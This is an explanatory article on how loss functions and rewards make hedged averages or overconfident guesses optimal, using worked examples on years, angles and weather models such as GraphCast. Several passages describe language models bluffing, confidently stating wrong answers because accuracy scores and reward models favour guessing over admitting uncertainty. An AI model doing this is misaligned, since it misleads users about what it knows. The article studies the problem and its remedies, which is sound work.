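# Training objectives that reward evasive hedging instead of committed honest answers

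## Honest uncertainty, evasive hedging and bluffing

A training objective assigns a numerical score to each output of a machine-learning model during training. Training adjusts the model to lower the score if it is a loss, or to raise it if it is a reward. Models often have to answer without enough information to be sure, and the objective then determines which kind of answer scores best. This may be a plain statement of the most likely answer and its probability, a compromise between two answers, a vague sentence, a refusal, or a guess stated with no sign of doubt. Designers often choose an objective for other reasons and find out later which of these they have encouraged.

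### One parcel, two scores

Suppose someone waiting for a parcel asks a neighbour when it will come. The neighbour knows that the courier makes one round at ten in the morning and another at three in the afternoon, and that the parcel has a 60% chance of being on the first and a 40% chance of being on the second. These probabilities are the neighbour's belief. Statisticians call such a belief multimodal because it has separate likely answers with little or nothing between them. The neighbour's answer is the report. Any score has to be based on the report and the actual delivery time, because nobody else can see the belief.

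Suppose the loss is the squared error in hours. The neighbour cannot know the loss in advance but can calculate the expected loss, which is the average of the possible losses weighted by their probabilities. "Ten o'clock" has a loss of 0 if the parcel comes on the first round and 25 if it comes on the second, so its expected loss is 0.4 × 25 = 10. The expected loss for "three o'clock" is 0.6 × 25 = 15. "Noon" is two hours out in one case and three in the other, so its expected loss is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 9 = 6. No other time has a lower expected loss, so noon is the optimal report under squared error, even though the neighbour is sure that the parcel will not come at noon.

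If we replace the loss with a reward of 1 for naming the right hour and 0 for any other answer, "ten o'clock" has an expected reward of 0.6, "three o'clock" 0.4 and "noon" 0. The neighbour's best answer changes from noon to ten o'clock, even though he knows no more than before.

### Four ways to answer

The neighbour could say, "Ten o'clock, 60% likely." This is a committed honest answer, meaning the answer he thinks most likely together with the probability he gives it. It names one time, it can turn out wrong, and it lets the listener plan to stay in for the morning and keep waiting if nobody rings at ten. The percentage therefore doesn't make the answer evasive, although many people hear percentages as a way of avoiding the question.

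An evasive hedge is a report that is less informative than the speaker's belief and that the speaker gives because it scores better. For example, a speaker may believe that a parcel will arrive on either the morning or the afternoon delivery round tomorrow, and that the morning is more likely. "Some time tomorrow" is an obvious hedge. "Noon" is also a hedge, but it is harder to spot because it sounds exact. A listener who comes home at noon has already missed the more likely round. An answer can therefore sound confident without being informative. This matters most for models that output only a number, because a number on its own always looks like a commitment.

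A bluff is the opposite error. It expresses more confidence than the belief behind it, again because that scores better. "Ten o'clock, no question" would be a bluff. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe a real case in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available language model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply with a date only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. At most one of those dates could have been more likely than not, so at least two of the replies showed more confidence than the model's information could support.

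The last option is abstention, an explicit refusal to answer such as "I don't know". It needs a separate name because many scoring schemes give it a fixed score, often zero. Abstention can be honest. Someone who has never heard of the courier describes his belief well enough by saying "I don't know". The neighbour, who puts 60% on one time and 40% on another, would be withholding information by giving the same answer.

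The same goes for vague answers, so you can rarely tell from the wording alone which of the four a report is. Kalai and colleagues compare a student who bluffs "September 30" in an exam with one who writes "Sometime in autumn". The vague phrase fully expresses the second student's belief if that belief is spread evenly over the autumn, but it is a hedge if the student is 90% sure of September 30.

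Stated probabilities make the comparison easier. The forecasting platform Metaculus uses the example of a fair die landing on six in its *Scores FAQ*. A forecaster who believes the chance is one in six, about 17%, can report 17%, something more extreme such as 5%, or something less extreme such as 30%. In the terms used here, reporting 5% to get a better score is bluffing, and reporting 30% for the same reason is hedging.

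Both definitions contain the word "because", which suggests a motive when applied to a person. For a model, it means only that this kind of report scored better in training and so became more frequent. Applying the definitions therefore doesn't require showing that the model intends anything.

### Calibration

It takes many deliveries to show whether "60%" was a good forecast. A forecaster is calibrated if the events he gives a 60% chance happen about 60% of the time, and likewise for every other figure he uses. Meteorologists usually call this reliability.

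A forecaster can be calibrated without being honest, although the two are easy to confuse. Suppose that six parcels in ten come on the morning round over the year, and that the neighbour answers "ten o'clock, 60%" every day. He is calibrated, and he would be even if a friend at the depot told him each morning which round the parcel was on and he kept quiet about it. But his forecasts would lack resolution, which *Forecast verification*, an online guide that meteorologists maintain, defines as the ability of forecasts to sort events into groups with different frequencies of outcomes. He gives the same figure every day, so his forecasts make only one group.

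The guide also records the meteorologist Allan Murphy's 1993 distinction between consistency, which is how well a forecast matches the forecaster's own best judgement, and quality, which is how well it matches what happened. Hedging and bluffing are failures of consistency. They often reduce quality too, but a badly informed forecaster can often be wrong without doing either.

### Where the word comes from

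Weather forecasters faced these problems long before anyone trained a neural network. In March 1884, Sergeant John Finley began issuing tornado forecasts twice a day for eighteen regions of the United States, and for the first three months he claimed 95.6% to 98.6% accuracy. A critic pointed out that anyone could reach 98.2% by forecasting "no tornado" every time. According to the counts in *Forecast verification*, Finley forecast a tornado 100 times and was right 28 times, while 23 tornadoes came on the 2,703 occasions when he forecast none. A tornado was thus more than thirty times as likely when he forecast one as when he didn't. Never forecasting one would have discarded that information but given him a higher accuracy score.

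"Hedging" comes from betting, where it means placing money on the opposite side to limit a loss. In 1967, Murphy and Edward Epstein gave it a technical meaning: a forecaster hedges when his forecast differs from what he truly believes. In *Playing the score*, a set of workshop slides, the statistician Ian Jolliffe compares two positions from their article. The first is that a meteorologist who issues probabilities should not hedge, because the probabilities ought to express his beliefs. The second, which goes back to a 1952 panel discussion, is that a meteorologist working under a particular scoring system "can, and should, be expected to" hedge to get the best score. Jolliffe calls this "playing the score". He finds both positions plausible and reconciles them by using only scores that leave nothing to gain by hedging. For probabilities, these are proper scoring rules, under which stating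 one's belief is optimal.

Pressure to hedge can come from how forecasts are compared, not only from how each one is scored. In *How Traditional NWS Verification Encourages "Hedging", and a Possible Remedy*, Colin blamed the way the US National Weather Service compared forecasts with one another. A forecaster who gains only by beating a rival may do better to move away from the rival's figure than to state a belief that agrees with it.

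Under the meteorologists' definition, any difference between a forecaster's belief and her forecast is hedging, whether the forecast is more or less confident than the belief. Jolliffe and Stephenson use this definition in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* (2008). One of their examples is the linear score, where the loss is the distance between the forecast and the outcome, with rain counting as 1 and no rain as 0. If a forecaster believes that rain is 70% likely and says 70%, her expected loss is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. If she says 100%, it is 0.3 × 1 = 0.30. The linear score always favours a move to 0 or 1, except at a belief of exactly one half, where every forecast has the same expected loss. Jolliffe and Stephenson call that move hedging, although in ordinary English the word means close to the opposite.

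Jolliffe himself noticed a problem with the 1967 definition. Many forecasts have to be a single value, such as a temperature, while the forecaster's belief is a spread of probabilities. The definition counts every such forecast as a hedge, even though it is more definite than the belief and the forecaster is not after a better score. The usual solution is to give forecasters a directive, such as "forecast the mean", and to choose a score that matches it. A person who follows the directive is then doing what the job requires. The directive still has to be a sensible one, because in the parcel example "forecast the mean" produces the answer "noon".

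From here on, "hedge" means only to say less than one believes, and "bluff" means to say more. The two need separate names because a remedy for one can worsen the other. For example, a heavy penalty for wrong answers discourages bluffing, but it also makes vague answers more attractive if the grader doesn't penalize them.

### How a language model gets its objective

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model processes a large body of text and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a probability of 90% gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 1% gives about 4.6. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text, so pretraining tends to produce a kind of calibration. *Evaluating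 large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) cites both a formal result to that effect and measurements on pretrained models. This calibration applies to the probabilities the model assigns internally to continuations of a text. A percentage that the model writes in a sentence is part of the text it generates, and it can be badly calibrated even when the internal probabilities are good. The loss also measures only fit to the text, so pretraining teaches the model to predict false sentences in the data just as it does true ones.

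Later stages work on whole answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer, a grader gives it a reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more probable. Where a program can verify the result, as with a sum or code that must pass tests, the grader can be a checker that gives a correctness reward: 1 for an answer it accepts and 0 for any other. Most questions have no such checker. For these, developers collect judgements from people or another AI system about which of two answers is better, then train a second model, called the reward model, to predict those judgements, and use its predictions as the reward. The predictions reflect the judges' tastes as well as their knowledge, and according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human annotators often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one.

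For a given belief, a training objective favours the report with the lowest expected loss or the highest expected reward. A correctness reward gives "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected reward. This is the core of Kalai and colleagues' complaint about accuracy scores. With a reward model, the reward is the model's rating, and an answer's truth affects that rating only to the extent that the judges could recognise it.

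Training may not produce the answers that its objective rewards most. Kalai and colleagues note that a perfect next-word predictor trained on unlimited, error-free text would never produce a falsehood, but real training data are finite. In their simplified setting, facts such as birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes. Reinforcement learning can fall short for a different reason. It only strengthens answers that the model actually produces, so a model that never gives the answer "I don't know" during training will not learn that it would have been rewarded. Calculating the optimal report therefore shows the direction in which training pushes a model, but how far a particular model has moved has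 to be measured.

Telling whether a confident false answer is a bluff or an honest mistake requires evidence of what the model believes. One source of evidence is the model's own assessment of its answers. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites work by Kadavath and colleagues, who found that larger models can assess their own answers and are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. The model is bluffing if it had good reason to doubt the answer but stated it flatly anyway, whereas the mistake is honest if its information pointed firmly to the wrong answer. An honest mistake comes from what the model learned, so a better score for expressing doubt would do little to correct it.

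## Working out which answer a loss rewards

In the parcel example, the neighbour's best answer moved from noon to ten o'clock when the score changed. The calculation runs the same way for any loss:

1. Write down the belief: the possible outcomes and their probabilities.
2. List the reports that the output format allows.
3. Calculate the expected loss of each report.
4. Take the report with the lowest.

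Statisticians call this optimal report the Bayes rule. For a reward, take the report with the highest expected reward instead.

### 1920 or 1980

Suppose a model has to give the year of a factory strike. Two strikes at the factory fit the description, and the model's information supports a probability of 0.6 for 1920 and 0.4 for 1980. The model outputs a number, so it can report any year. Here are the expected losses of four reports under four ways of scoring. In the last two columns, the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

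| Report | Squared error | Absolute error | Exact match | Correct within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 1,440 | 24 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1944 | 864 | 28.8 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 1950 | 900 | 30 | 1 | 0 |
| 1980 | 2,160 | 36 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Under squared error, the optimal answer is 1944, a year when there was certainly no strike. Under absolute error and exact match, it is 1920. If the grader accepts any answer within 30 years, 1950 is guaranteed a perfect score because it is exactly 30 years from both candidates, 1920 and 1980, even though the model's own information rules out 1950.

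A tolerance of 29 years removes the sure win, since no year is then close enough to both strikes. But the score still gives the model no reason to prefer 1920 to any other year from 1891 to 1949, because they all have the same 60% chance of counting as correct.

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2010) discusses a proposal from survival analysis to use a tolerance like this, accepting a predicted lifetime if it is right to within a factor of two. A prediction of two months would count as accurate if the patient died after one to four months. A doctor who expects death at either one month or four, and at no time between, would therefore score best by predicting two months.

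### Why squared error gives the mean and absolute error the median

Write x for the report, Y for the unknown outcome and m for the mean of the belief, which in the example is 0.6 × 1920 + 0.4 × 1980 = 1944. The error x − Y is the sum of x − m and m − Y. Squaring that sum gives

(x − Y)² = (x − m)² + 2(x − m)(m − Y) + (m − Y)².

Now average over the belief. The middle term disappears because m − Y averages to zero, and the last term becomes the variance of the belief. So

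expected squared error = (x − m)² + variance.

The variance, which is 864 here, does not depend on the reported answer x. The other term is smallest, at zero, when x = m. The formula also reproduces the first column of the table, since 1920 is 24 years from the mean and 864 + 24² = 1,440.

Under absolute error, moving the report one year later adds a year of error if the outcome lies at or before the old report and removes a year if it lies at or after the new one. The move therefore lowers the expected loss as long as more than half the probability lies at or after the new report. The expected loss is lowest at the median, the point with at most half the probability on either side. In the example, each year's move from 1920 towards 1980 adds 0.6 to the expected loss and removes 0.4, a net increase of 0.2. Moving to 1944 raises the expected loss by 24 × 0.2 = 4.8, from 24 to 28.8.

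Absolute error does not always prevent hedging. If 1920 and 1980 were equally likely, every answer from 1920 to 1980 would have an expected loss of 30, so training would not discourage answers in the middle. If 1920 and 1980 instead had 49% each and 1950 had the remaining 2%, the expected loss would be lowest at the median, 1950, which is 98% likely to be wrong. *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* (Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) gives a milder example, in which a language model guesses the star rating for a keyboard review. It gives 30% to one star, 30% to three and 40% to five. Five stars is the most likely rating, but three is the median and has the lower expected absolute error, 1.4 against 1.8.

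### Which summaries a loss can elicit

The mean, the median and the mode (the most likely value) are summaries of a belief. Gneiting calls a loss consistent for a summary if, whatever the belief, no other report has a lower expected loss than that summary. The loss is strictly consistent if every other report has a higher expected loss. A summary is elicitable if at least one loss is strictly consistent for it.

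The table below lists the common cases, where x is the report and y is the outcome. The quantile and expectile formulas come from *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015).

| Loss | Optimal report | 1920/1980 example |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error: (x − y)² | Mean | 1944 |
| Absolute error: the distance between x and y | Median | 1920 |
| Quantile loss: a(y − x) if the report is too low, (1 − a)(x − y) if too high | Quantile at level a | 1980 for a = 0.9 |
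| Asymmetric squared error: a(y − x)² if too low, (1 − a)(x − y)² if too high | Expectile at level a | About 1971 for a = 0.9 |
| Exact match: 0 if x = y, otherwise 1 | Mode, if the outcomes are separate values | 1920 |
| Tolerance: 0 if x is within c of y, otherwise 1 | Midpoint of the interval of length 2c that holds the most probability | 1950 for c = 30 |

A quantile at level 0.9 is a value that the outcome has a 90% chance of not exceeding. An expectile is a weighted mean. At level 0.9, outcomes above it weigh nine times as much as outcomes below it, and at level 0.5 it is the ordinary mean. According to *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* (2022), quantiles are informative about how often losses occur and expectiles about how large they are. Because an expectile is still an average, the example yields 1971, another year without a strike.

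Gneiting uses a simulation to show how misleading scores can be when the loss doesn't match the summary. Three forecasters predict a volatile asset price 100,000 times. A statistician knows the process that generates the prices and always reports the true mean, an optimist always says 5, and a pessimist always says 0.05. The statistician scores best by a wide margin on squared error. The pessimist does slightly better than the statistician on absolute error (0.96 against 0.97) and about eighteen times better on absolute percentage error. The optimist scores best when the error is divided by the forecast instead of the outcome.

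The statistician's knowledge was not at fault, because a forecaster who has the same knowledge but is told the loss in advance does at least as well as everyone else on all four measures. For percentage error, that forecaster does so by answering one ten-billionth every day. In three of the four business surveys that Gneiting collected, between 44% and 52% of respondents used percentage error.

### Changing the shape of the loss

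If squared error produces 1944, an obvious thought is to try a different curve. Whether this helps depends on whether the new loss leaves a particular family. Gneiting restates a result that Leonard Savage published in 1971: under mild smoothness conditions, a loss is consistent for the mean if and only if it has the form

S(x, y) = φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x),

where φ is a convex function, one that curves upwards or runs straight, and φ′ is its slope. Mathematicians call these Bregman losses. Choosing φ(t) = t² gives squared error. For positive quantities, φ(t) = t log t gives y log(y/x) − y + x, which looks nothing like it.

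All of them elicit the mean, m, because the expected loss of reporting x exceeds that of reporting m by φ(m) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(m − x). This is the height of the curve at m above its tangent at x, and a convex curve never dips below its tangents. So no report has a lower expected loss than the mean, and if φ is strictly convex, every other report has a higher one. Swapping one strictly convex Bregman loss for another therefore leaves the best report at 1944.

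The choice of Bregman loss can still matter in practice. Ehm and colleagues point out that real forecasts are hardly ever ideal, and the ranking of two imperfect forecasts may depend on which Bregman loss is used.

Averaging the years gave an absurd date, but the mean is the right answer when the question asks for a probability. The probability of an event is the mean of a variable that is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If we ask the model for the probability that the strike was in 1920 and score its answer with squared error, the optimal report is therefore 0.6, which is exactly the probability the model assigns.

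### Summaries that no loss can elicit

Some summaries cannot be elicited by any loss. An elicitable summary has to pass Kent Osband's test: if two beliefs have the same value of the summary, every mixture of them must have that value too. The variance fails this test, because certainty about 1920 and certainty about 1980 both have variance 0, but the 60/40 mixture has variance 864. One therefore cannot train a model to report its variance by scoring that number alone against outcomes. *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval* (Dearborn and Frongillo, 2018) gives the example of obtaining the variance indirectly, by eliciting the mean of Y and the mean of Y², then subtracting the square of the first from the second.

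The mode matters more here because the natural instruction to someone who hedges is "say what you think most likely." When outcomes are discrete, an exact-match loss rewards reporting the mode. On a continuous scale, every report has zero probability of matching the outcome exactly, so all reports have the same expected score.

Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021), in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?*, proved that no loss elicits the mode, even if beliefs are limited to those with a smooth density and a single peak. They start by assuming that some loss does elicit it. If a belief is spread almost evenly over an interval, with a very slight peak at a point p, then reporting p must have a lower expected loss than reporting another point q. As the peak shrinks to nothing, p must still do at least as well as q under the perfectly even belief. The same reasoning with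 the peak at q shows that q does at least as well as p, so the two must have the same average loss over the interval.

This holds for every interval that contains both points. Comparing intervals of different lengths shows that p and q have the same loss for almost every outcome that does not lie between them, and a further step extends this to the outcomes between them. The supposed loss therefore does not depend on the report, so it cannot elicit anything.

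In practice, people use the tolerance loss with a small c and hope that the answer lands near the peak. Dearborn and Frongillo describe an experiment by Claudio Heinrich that tested this on a density with two peaks, one higher than the other. He ran 1,000 trials at each of six tolerances, and the estimate landed nearer the higher peak at most 438 times at any tolerance. Narrowing the tolerance below 0.1 made the results worse. Dearborn and Frongillo also prove that the mode, unlike the variance, cannot be computed from any finite list of the usual well-behaved summaries.

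The designer can fix this by dividing the scale into separate answers, such as whole years or decades, but the choice of division affects which answer is most likely. *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (Blau and Michaeli, 2017) shows how large this effect can be. Blau and Michaeli drew pictures from a collection of 54,000 handwritten digits and 5,400 blanks, added noise, and restored each picture by choosing the single most likely original. As the noise increased, more of the restorations were blank. All the blanks are the same picture, while the digits divide their probability among thousands of slightly different ones. Rewarding only exact matches therefore made "blank" the optimal answer, even though digits were ten times as common.

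All of these results assume that the outcome eventually becomes known. *Elicitability* (2025) deals with a harder problem, eliciting beliefs about a quantity that nobody observes directly, such as the bias of a coin. One toss is enough to elicit the mean belief about the bias, using the squared error between the report and the toss (1 for heads, 0 for tails) as the loss. Eliciting the median or the mode takes as much data as eliciting the entire belief.

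### Why a convex loss discourages sampling

A model could avoid giving averages by sampling from its belief, answering 1920 six times in ten and 1980 the other four. Every answer would then be a year it considers possible, but training with many common losses discourages this kind of sampling.

A loss is convex in the report if, for any fixed outcome, its graph never rises above the straight line between two of its points. Squared and absolute error both qualify. Jensen's inequality concerns any convex function f and random quantity X: applying f to the average of X gives a result no larger than the average of f(X). Let X be a report sampled from the belief, independently of the outcome, and let m again be the mean. For any particular outcome y,

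L(m, y) ≤ average over X of L(X, y).

The inequality holds for every y, so it still holds after averaging over the outcomes. The left side is then the expected loss from reporting the mean and the right side is the expected loss from sampling, so reporting the mean never has a higher expected loss than sampling.

Under squared error, sampling an answer from the belief has exactly twice the expected loss of reporting the mean. X and Y are independent and have the same mean and variance, so the average of (X − Y)² is the sum of their variances, or twice the variance of the belief. Reporting the mean has an expected loss equal to the variance. In the example, the sampled year and the true year differ with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, and each mismatch has a loss of 60² = 3,600. The expected loss is therefore 0.48 × 3,600 = 1,728, twice the 864 for answering 1944.

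Under absolute error, sampling and answering 1944 tie instead, both with an expected loss of 28.8 (for sampling, 0.48 × 60). Answering the median, 1920, is better than either, with an expected loss of 24. Exact match isn't convex, and it reverses the order by ranking sampling above 1944, because a sampled year is right 52% of the time while 1944 is never right. Answering 1920 is still the best of the three, at 60%.

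The factor of two matters in image restoration, where a model reconstructs a clean picture from a damaged one. Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad (2024) note in *Posterior-Mean Rectified Flow* that the mean of all the plausible originals is typically too smooth. Many developers sample instead and accept the doubled error. Ohayon and colleagues reduce that error by first predicting the mean and then using a second model to turn it into a realistic picture. They proved that the squared error of an idealised version of this method is never higher than that of sampling. But if any output is allowed, the blurred mean still has the lowest squared error, so a designer who wants sharp pictures can't get them by minimising squared error alone.

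### One language model, several reports

With a language model, the choice of which answer to report can come after training. Pretraining scores the probabilities of tokens, and as Su and Lease (2026) explain in *RELISH*, that loss ignores numerical distance. If the right answer is 1.0, it does not treat 0.9 as closer than 0.1. A model can therefore keep "1920" and "1980" as separate possibilities, and asking for the most likely string then gives, at least approximately, the mode.

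Lukasik and colleagues apply the four steps at this point. They draw 16 answers from the model, treat them as its belief, and output the mean if the metric is squared error or the median if it is absolute error. On a test of rating how similar two sentences are from 0 to 5, this lowered the root-mean-square error of Google's smallest PaLM-2 model from 1.078 to 1.028. For the largest, the error fell only from 0.628 to 0.610. The larger models' answers were sometimes less spread out, and the choice of summary matters less when a belief is concentrated around one value.

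Su and Lease build the averaging into training. They use squared error to train a small network that reads the language model's internal activations and outputs one number. Across six datasets and four language models, its root-mean-square error was 19.7% lower than the next best method's. The tasks were rating sentence similarity, translation quality and code quality, where a score between two plausible scores is usually plausible too, so the results are no reason to expect sensible dates from the same design. Given the two strikes, a network that minimised squared error would output 1944, and nobody could recover the 60/40 belief from that number.

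### When an average is optimal, and when it is wanted

An uninformative average is optimal when the belief is spread over answers that lie far apart, the format allows answers between them, and the loss gives credit for being fairly near several answers at once. The problem shrinks or disappears if any of these conditions is missing.

Whether a loss rewards an answer between the two years depends on how it grows with distance. If it grows faster than in proportion, as squared error does, halving a large error reduces the loss more than the same shift increases it for a small error, so the best answer for a belief split between two years lies between them. If the loss grows more slowly, the best answer is one of the two years. With the square root of the distance as the loss, 1920 has an expected loss of about 3.1, while the in-between answer, 1944, has one of about 5.3. A tolerance wide enough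 to reach both years from an in-between answer makes the loss reward that answer again.

Restricting the answer format can prevent hedging even with squared error. If the model may answer only 1920 or 1980, it does best with 1920, which has an expected squared error of 1,440, compared with 2,160 for 1980. This doesn't always favor the most likely answer, because squared error rewards the allowed answer nearest the mean. If there were a third candidate between the two, that could be the least likely one.

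When a belief puts 99% on 1920, its mean is 1920.6, and no one would notice the difference. A wide belief with a single central peak is also fairly harmless, because its mean lies among the likely values.

Sometimes, though, the user wants the mean, as with ratings. A grade of 3.4 is meaningful for an essay, whereas 1944 was not the date of either strike. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compares two ways to get a verdict from a language model that grades other models' answers: taking its most likely grade, or averaging the possible grades, weighted by their probabilities. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons.

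The choice between mean and median also matters when forecasts are added together. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) gives an example of two products with the same skewed demand, averaging 2 units each. The means add up to 4, which is the mean of total demand whether or not the two demands are independent. The medians are about 1.68 each and add up to 3.36, but if the demands are independent, the median of the total is 3.67. A warehouse that plans from the sum of the medians is then using neither the median nor the mean of total demand.

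The same goes for goods that sell only occasionally. The textbook chapter *Error measures* warns that minimising absolute error can bias forecasts for such goods. Suppose a spare part sells no units on six days out of ten and five units on each of the other four. Its median daily demand is zero, so a shop that ordered by the median would never stock it. Its mean daily demand is two. The shop will never sell exactly two in a day, but two is the right number to multiply by thirty when ordering for the month.

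## Predicting numbers and angles without averaging

Under squared error, the model that put 60% on 1920 and 40% on 1980 did best by answering 1944, a year between the two. With directions, the average may not even lie between the candidates. Compass bearings of 359° and 1° are two degrees apart, both almost due north, but the average of the two numbers is 180°, due south. A model that gives the two bearings equal probability, and whose loss is squared error in degrees, scores best by answering 180°.

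This model makes an error even though it is hardly uncertain, because cutting the circle at north and laying it out as a line puts neighbouring directions on either side of north at opposite ends. Cutting the circle at another point would cause the same error there.

### Averaging on a circle

Developers usually avoid the cut by giving the network two targets, the cosine and the sine of the angle. These are the coordinates of a point on a circle of radius 1, where 359° and 1° are neighbours. Squared error elicits the mean of each coordinate, so the optimal report is the average of the points:

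C = average of cos θ, S = average of sin θ, R = √(C² + S²).

This average can be drawn as an arrow from the centre of the circle to the point (C, S). The arrow's direction is the mean direction, and Meilán-Vila, Francisco-Fernández and colleagues (2020), in *Nonparametric multivariate regression estimation for circular responses*, call its length, R, the mean resultant length. As with the years, the loss at the mean is the variance, which here is 1 − R² because every point on the circle has a squared length of 1.

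| Belief | Mean direction | R | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 359° or 1°, equal odds | 0° | 0.9998 | 0.0003 |
| 60° or 300°, equal odds | 0° | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0° (60%) or 180° (40%) | 0° | 0.2 | 0.96 |
| 0° or 180°, equal odds | None | 0 | 1 |
| Every direction equally likely | None | 0 | 1 |

The new targets fix the problem at north (first row) but don't prevent averaging (second row). If a car in a blurred photograph faces either 60° or 300°, the best arrow points to 0°, a direction the car can't be facing. In the third row, the two candidates are exact opposites, so they mostly cancel (0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2), and the arrow points to the likelier one but is very short. At equal odds they cancel completely, and the output is the same as that of a model with no information.

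### What an arrow of length 1 leaves out

Many designs rescale the network's output to length 1 so that it is always a point on the circle. The squared distance between two such points is 2(1 − cos d), where d is the angle between them, and developers often use 1 − cos d as the loss. Nguyen and Pham Ngoc (2025), in *Adaptive estimation for nonparametric circular regression with errors in variables*, work out the best report. If the mean direction is g, then reporting a direction f gives an average cosine of

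R cos(f − g).

This is largest when f = g, so the best report is still the mean direction, but the report no longer contains R. The model answers "0°" when it puts all its probability on 0°, when it gives the exact opposite direction a 40% chance, and when it splits its probability evenly between 60° and 300°. In the last case the answer is an evasive hedge, but the output is the same as for a firm answer.

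When R is 0, the formula gives 0 for every f, so all directions score the same and the output is arbitrary. Nguyen and Pham Ngoc exclude this case because an arrow of length zero has no direction. A small R can also cause large errors. If R is 0.02, a sideways error of 0.02 in the network's raw output turns the arrow by 45°, and this can't be detected after rescaling.

Keeping the raw length therefore preserves a useful warning, but different beliefs can produce the same length. An R of 0.5 can come from a belief split equally between exactly 60° and 300°, or from one spread evenly over every direction within about 109° of 0°. The true direction cannot be 0° in the first case, but in the second 0° is as good an answer as any.

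When opposite directions mean the same thing to the user, as with a rod whose ends look alike, the designer can simply double every angle before training and halve the model's answer afterwards. Doubling turns 30° and 210° into 60° and 420°, which are the same point on the circle.

### The double penalty

Squared error also rewards averaging over places. Suppose a storm of strength 1 will hit one of two towns, with equal odds. A forecaster who names the wrong town is penalized twice, once for missing the real storm and once for predicting a storm in the other town. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. Her loss is 2 if she is wrong and 0 if she is right, or 1 on average. Forecasting no storm in either town also has a loss of 1, because it always misses one storm. The forecast with the lowest expected loss is a storm of strength one half in both towns, which has a loss of 0.25 + 0.25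 = 0.5 even though that outcome can't happen.

Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, derive how much a forecast should fade under squared error. Let Y be the departure of some quantity from its normal value, scaled to have a standard deviation of 1. Let X be the forecast departure, with standard deviation s and a correlation of ρ with the truth. Both average zero. Expanding the square gives

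average of (X − Y)² = s² + 1 − 2sρ = (s − ρ)² + 1 − ρ².

The loss is lowest when s = ρ, meaning that the forecast's amplitude equals its correlation with the truth. If the correlation is 0.5, the lowest loss is 0.75, reached when the forecast shows only half the natural variation. At full amplitude the loss is 1.0, which is no better than forecasting normal weather every day. The minimum, 1 − ρ², has the same form as the 1 − R² for angles because in both cases the forecast shrinks further towards the average as the outcome becomes less predictable.

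On a real map the correlation depends on scale. A pressure system thousands of kilometres wide is fairly predictable five days ahead, while a squall line is not. Subich and colleagues split the map into waves of different lengths and show that the same result holds for each length separately. Training on squared error therefore leaves the large patterns nearly intact and weakens the small ones, which blurs the forecast. They checked this on GraphCast, a Google DeepMind weather model that forecasts six hours ahead and takes its own output as input to forecast further. As a coarse version trained, the amplitude of waves about 400 km long closely followed the correlation, first dropping and then partly recovering as the model learned to predict them.

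The blur matters most for dangerous weather. GraphCast's five-day forecast of Hurricane Ian in September 2022 was within about 125 km of the storm's true position but made the storm unrealistically weak. A hurricane is steered by large-scale winds, which are predictable, but its strength depends on a small core.

### Repairing GraphCast

For one wavelength, write a for the forecast amplitude, b for the true amplitude and c for the correlation. Subich and colleagues rewrite squared error as

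(a − b)² + 2ab(1 − c).

The first term is a penalty for the wrong amount of variation and the second for putting it in the wrong place. The second term contains a, so a model can reduce the penalty for misplaced storms by forecasting weaker ones. The repaired loss removes this option:

(a − b)² + 2 max(a², b²)(1 − c).

Lowering a below b now increases the first term and leaves the second unchanged. With b = 1 and c = 0.5, the half-strength forecast has a loss of 1.25 and the full-strength forecast has a loss of 1.0. Under squared error, the losses were 0.75 and 1.0. Better placement still lowers the loss because a higher c shrinks the second term.

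Subich and colleagues then used this loss to continue training a published version of GraphCast. This took about 26 days of computing on one graphics processor, compared with about a year to train models of similar size from scratch. They report that the model's effective resolution, the smallest scale it represents realistically, went from 1,250 km to 160 km. The improvement is real, but it isn't simply a factor of eight, because the two figures use different criteria. The original model's five-day forecasts had lost a quarter of their energy at 1,250 km. The retrained model never loses that much, so the 160 km figure marks the scale at which its longer forecasts start to contain too much fine variation.

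Storm strength gives clearer evidence. For tropical cyclones in the summer of 2022, the original model predicted winds that were too weak, and the error grew in longer-range forecasts. The retrained model came about as close to the observed strength as the weather analyses used to start the forecasts, which also somewhat underestimate it. Both models predicted the storms' positions equally well.

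The repair has drawbacks. At long range, the new model produces more small-scale variation than the real atmosphere. The method suits rain poorly because rain is local and never negative, and the team's probability forecasts for rain got worse at short range. The output is also still a single map with no probabilities. It shows a full-strength storm in a definite place, so a reader who doesn't know how the model was trained may be too confident about the storm's location.

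In *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026) ran ten AI weather models with very different designs and found that all those trained with squared error lost fine detail. They call the change to GraphCast's loss function a larger improvement than any change of architecture in the literature. That ranking relies on the same two resolution figures, so I put more weight on their comparison of the ten models. If models with different designs blur fine detail and share a loss function, the loss function is the more likely cause.

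### Letting the output hold the whole belief

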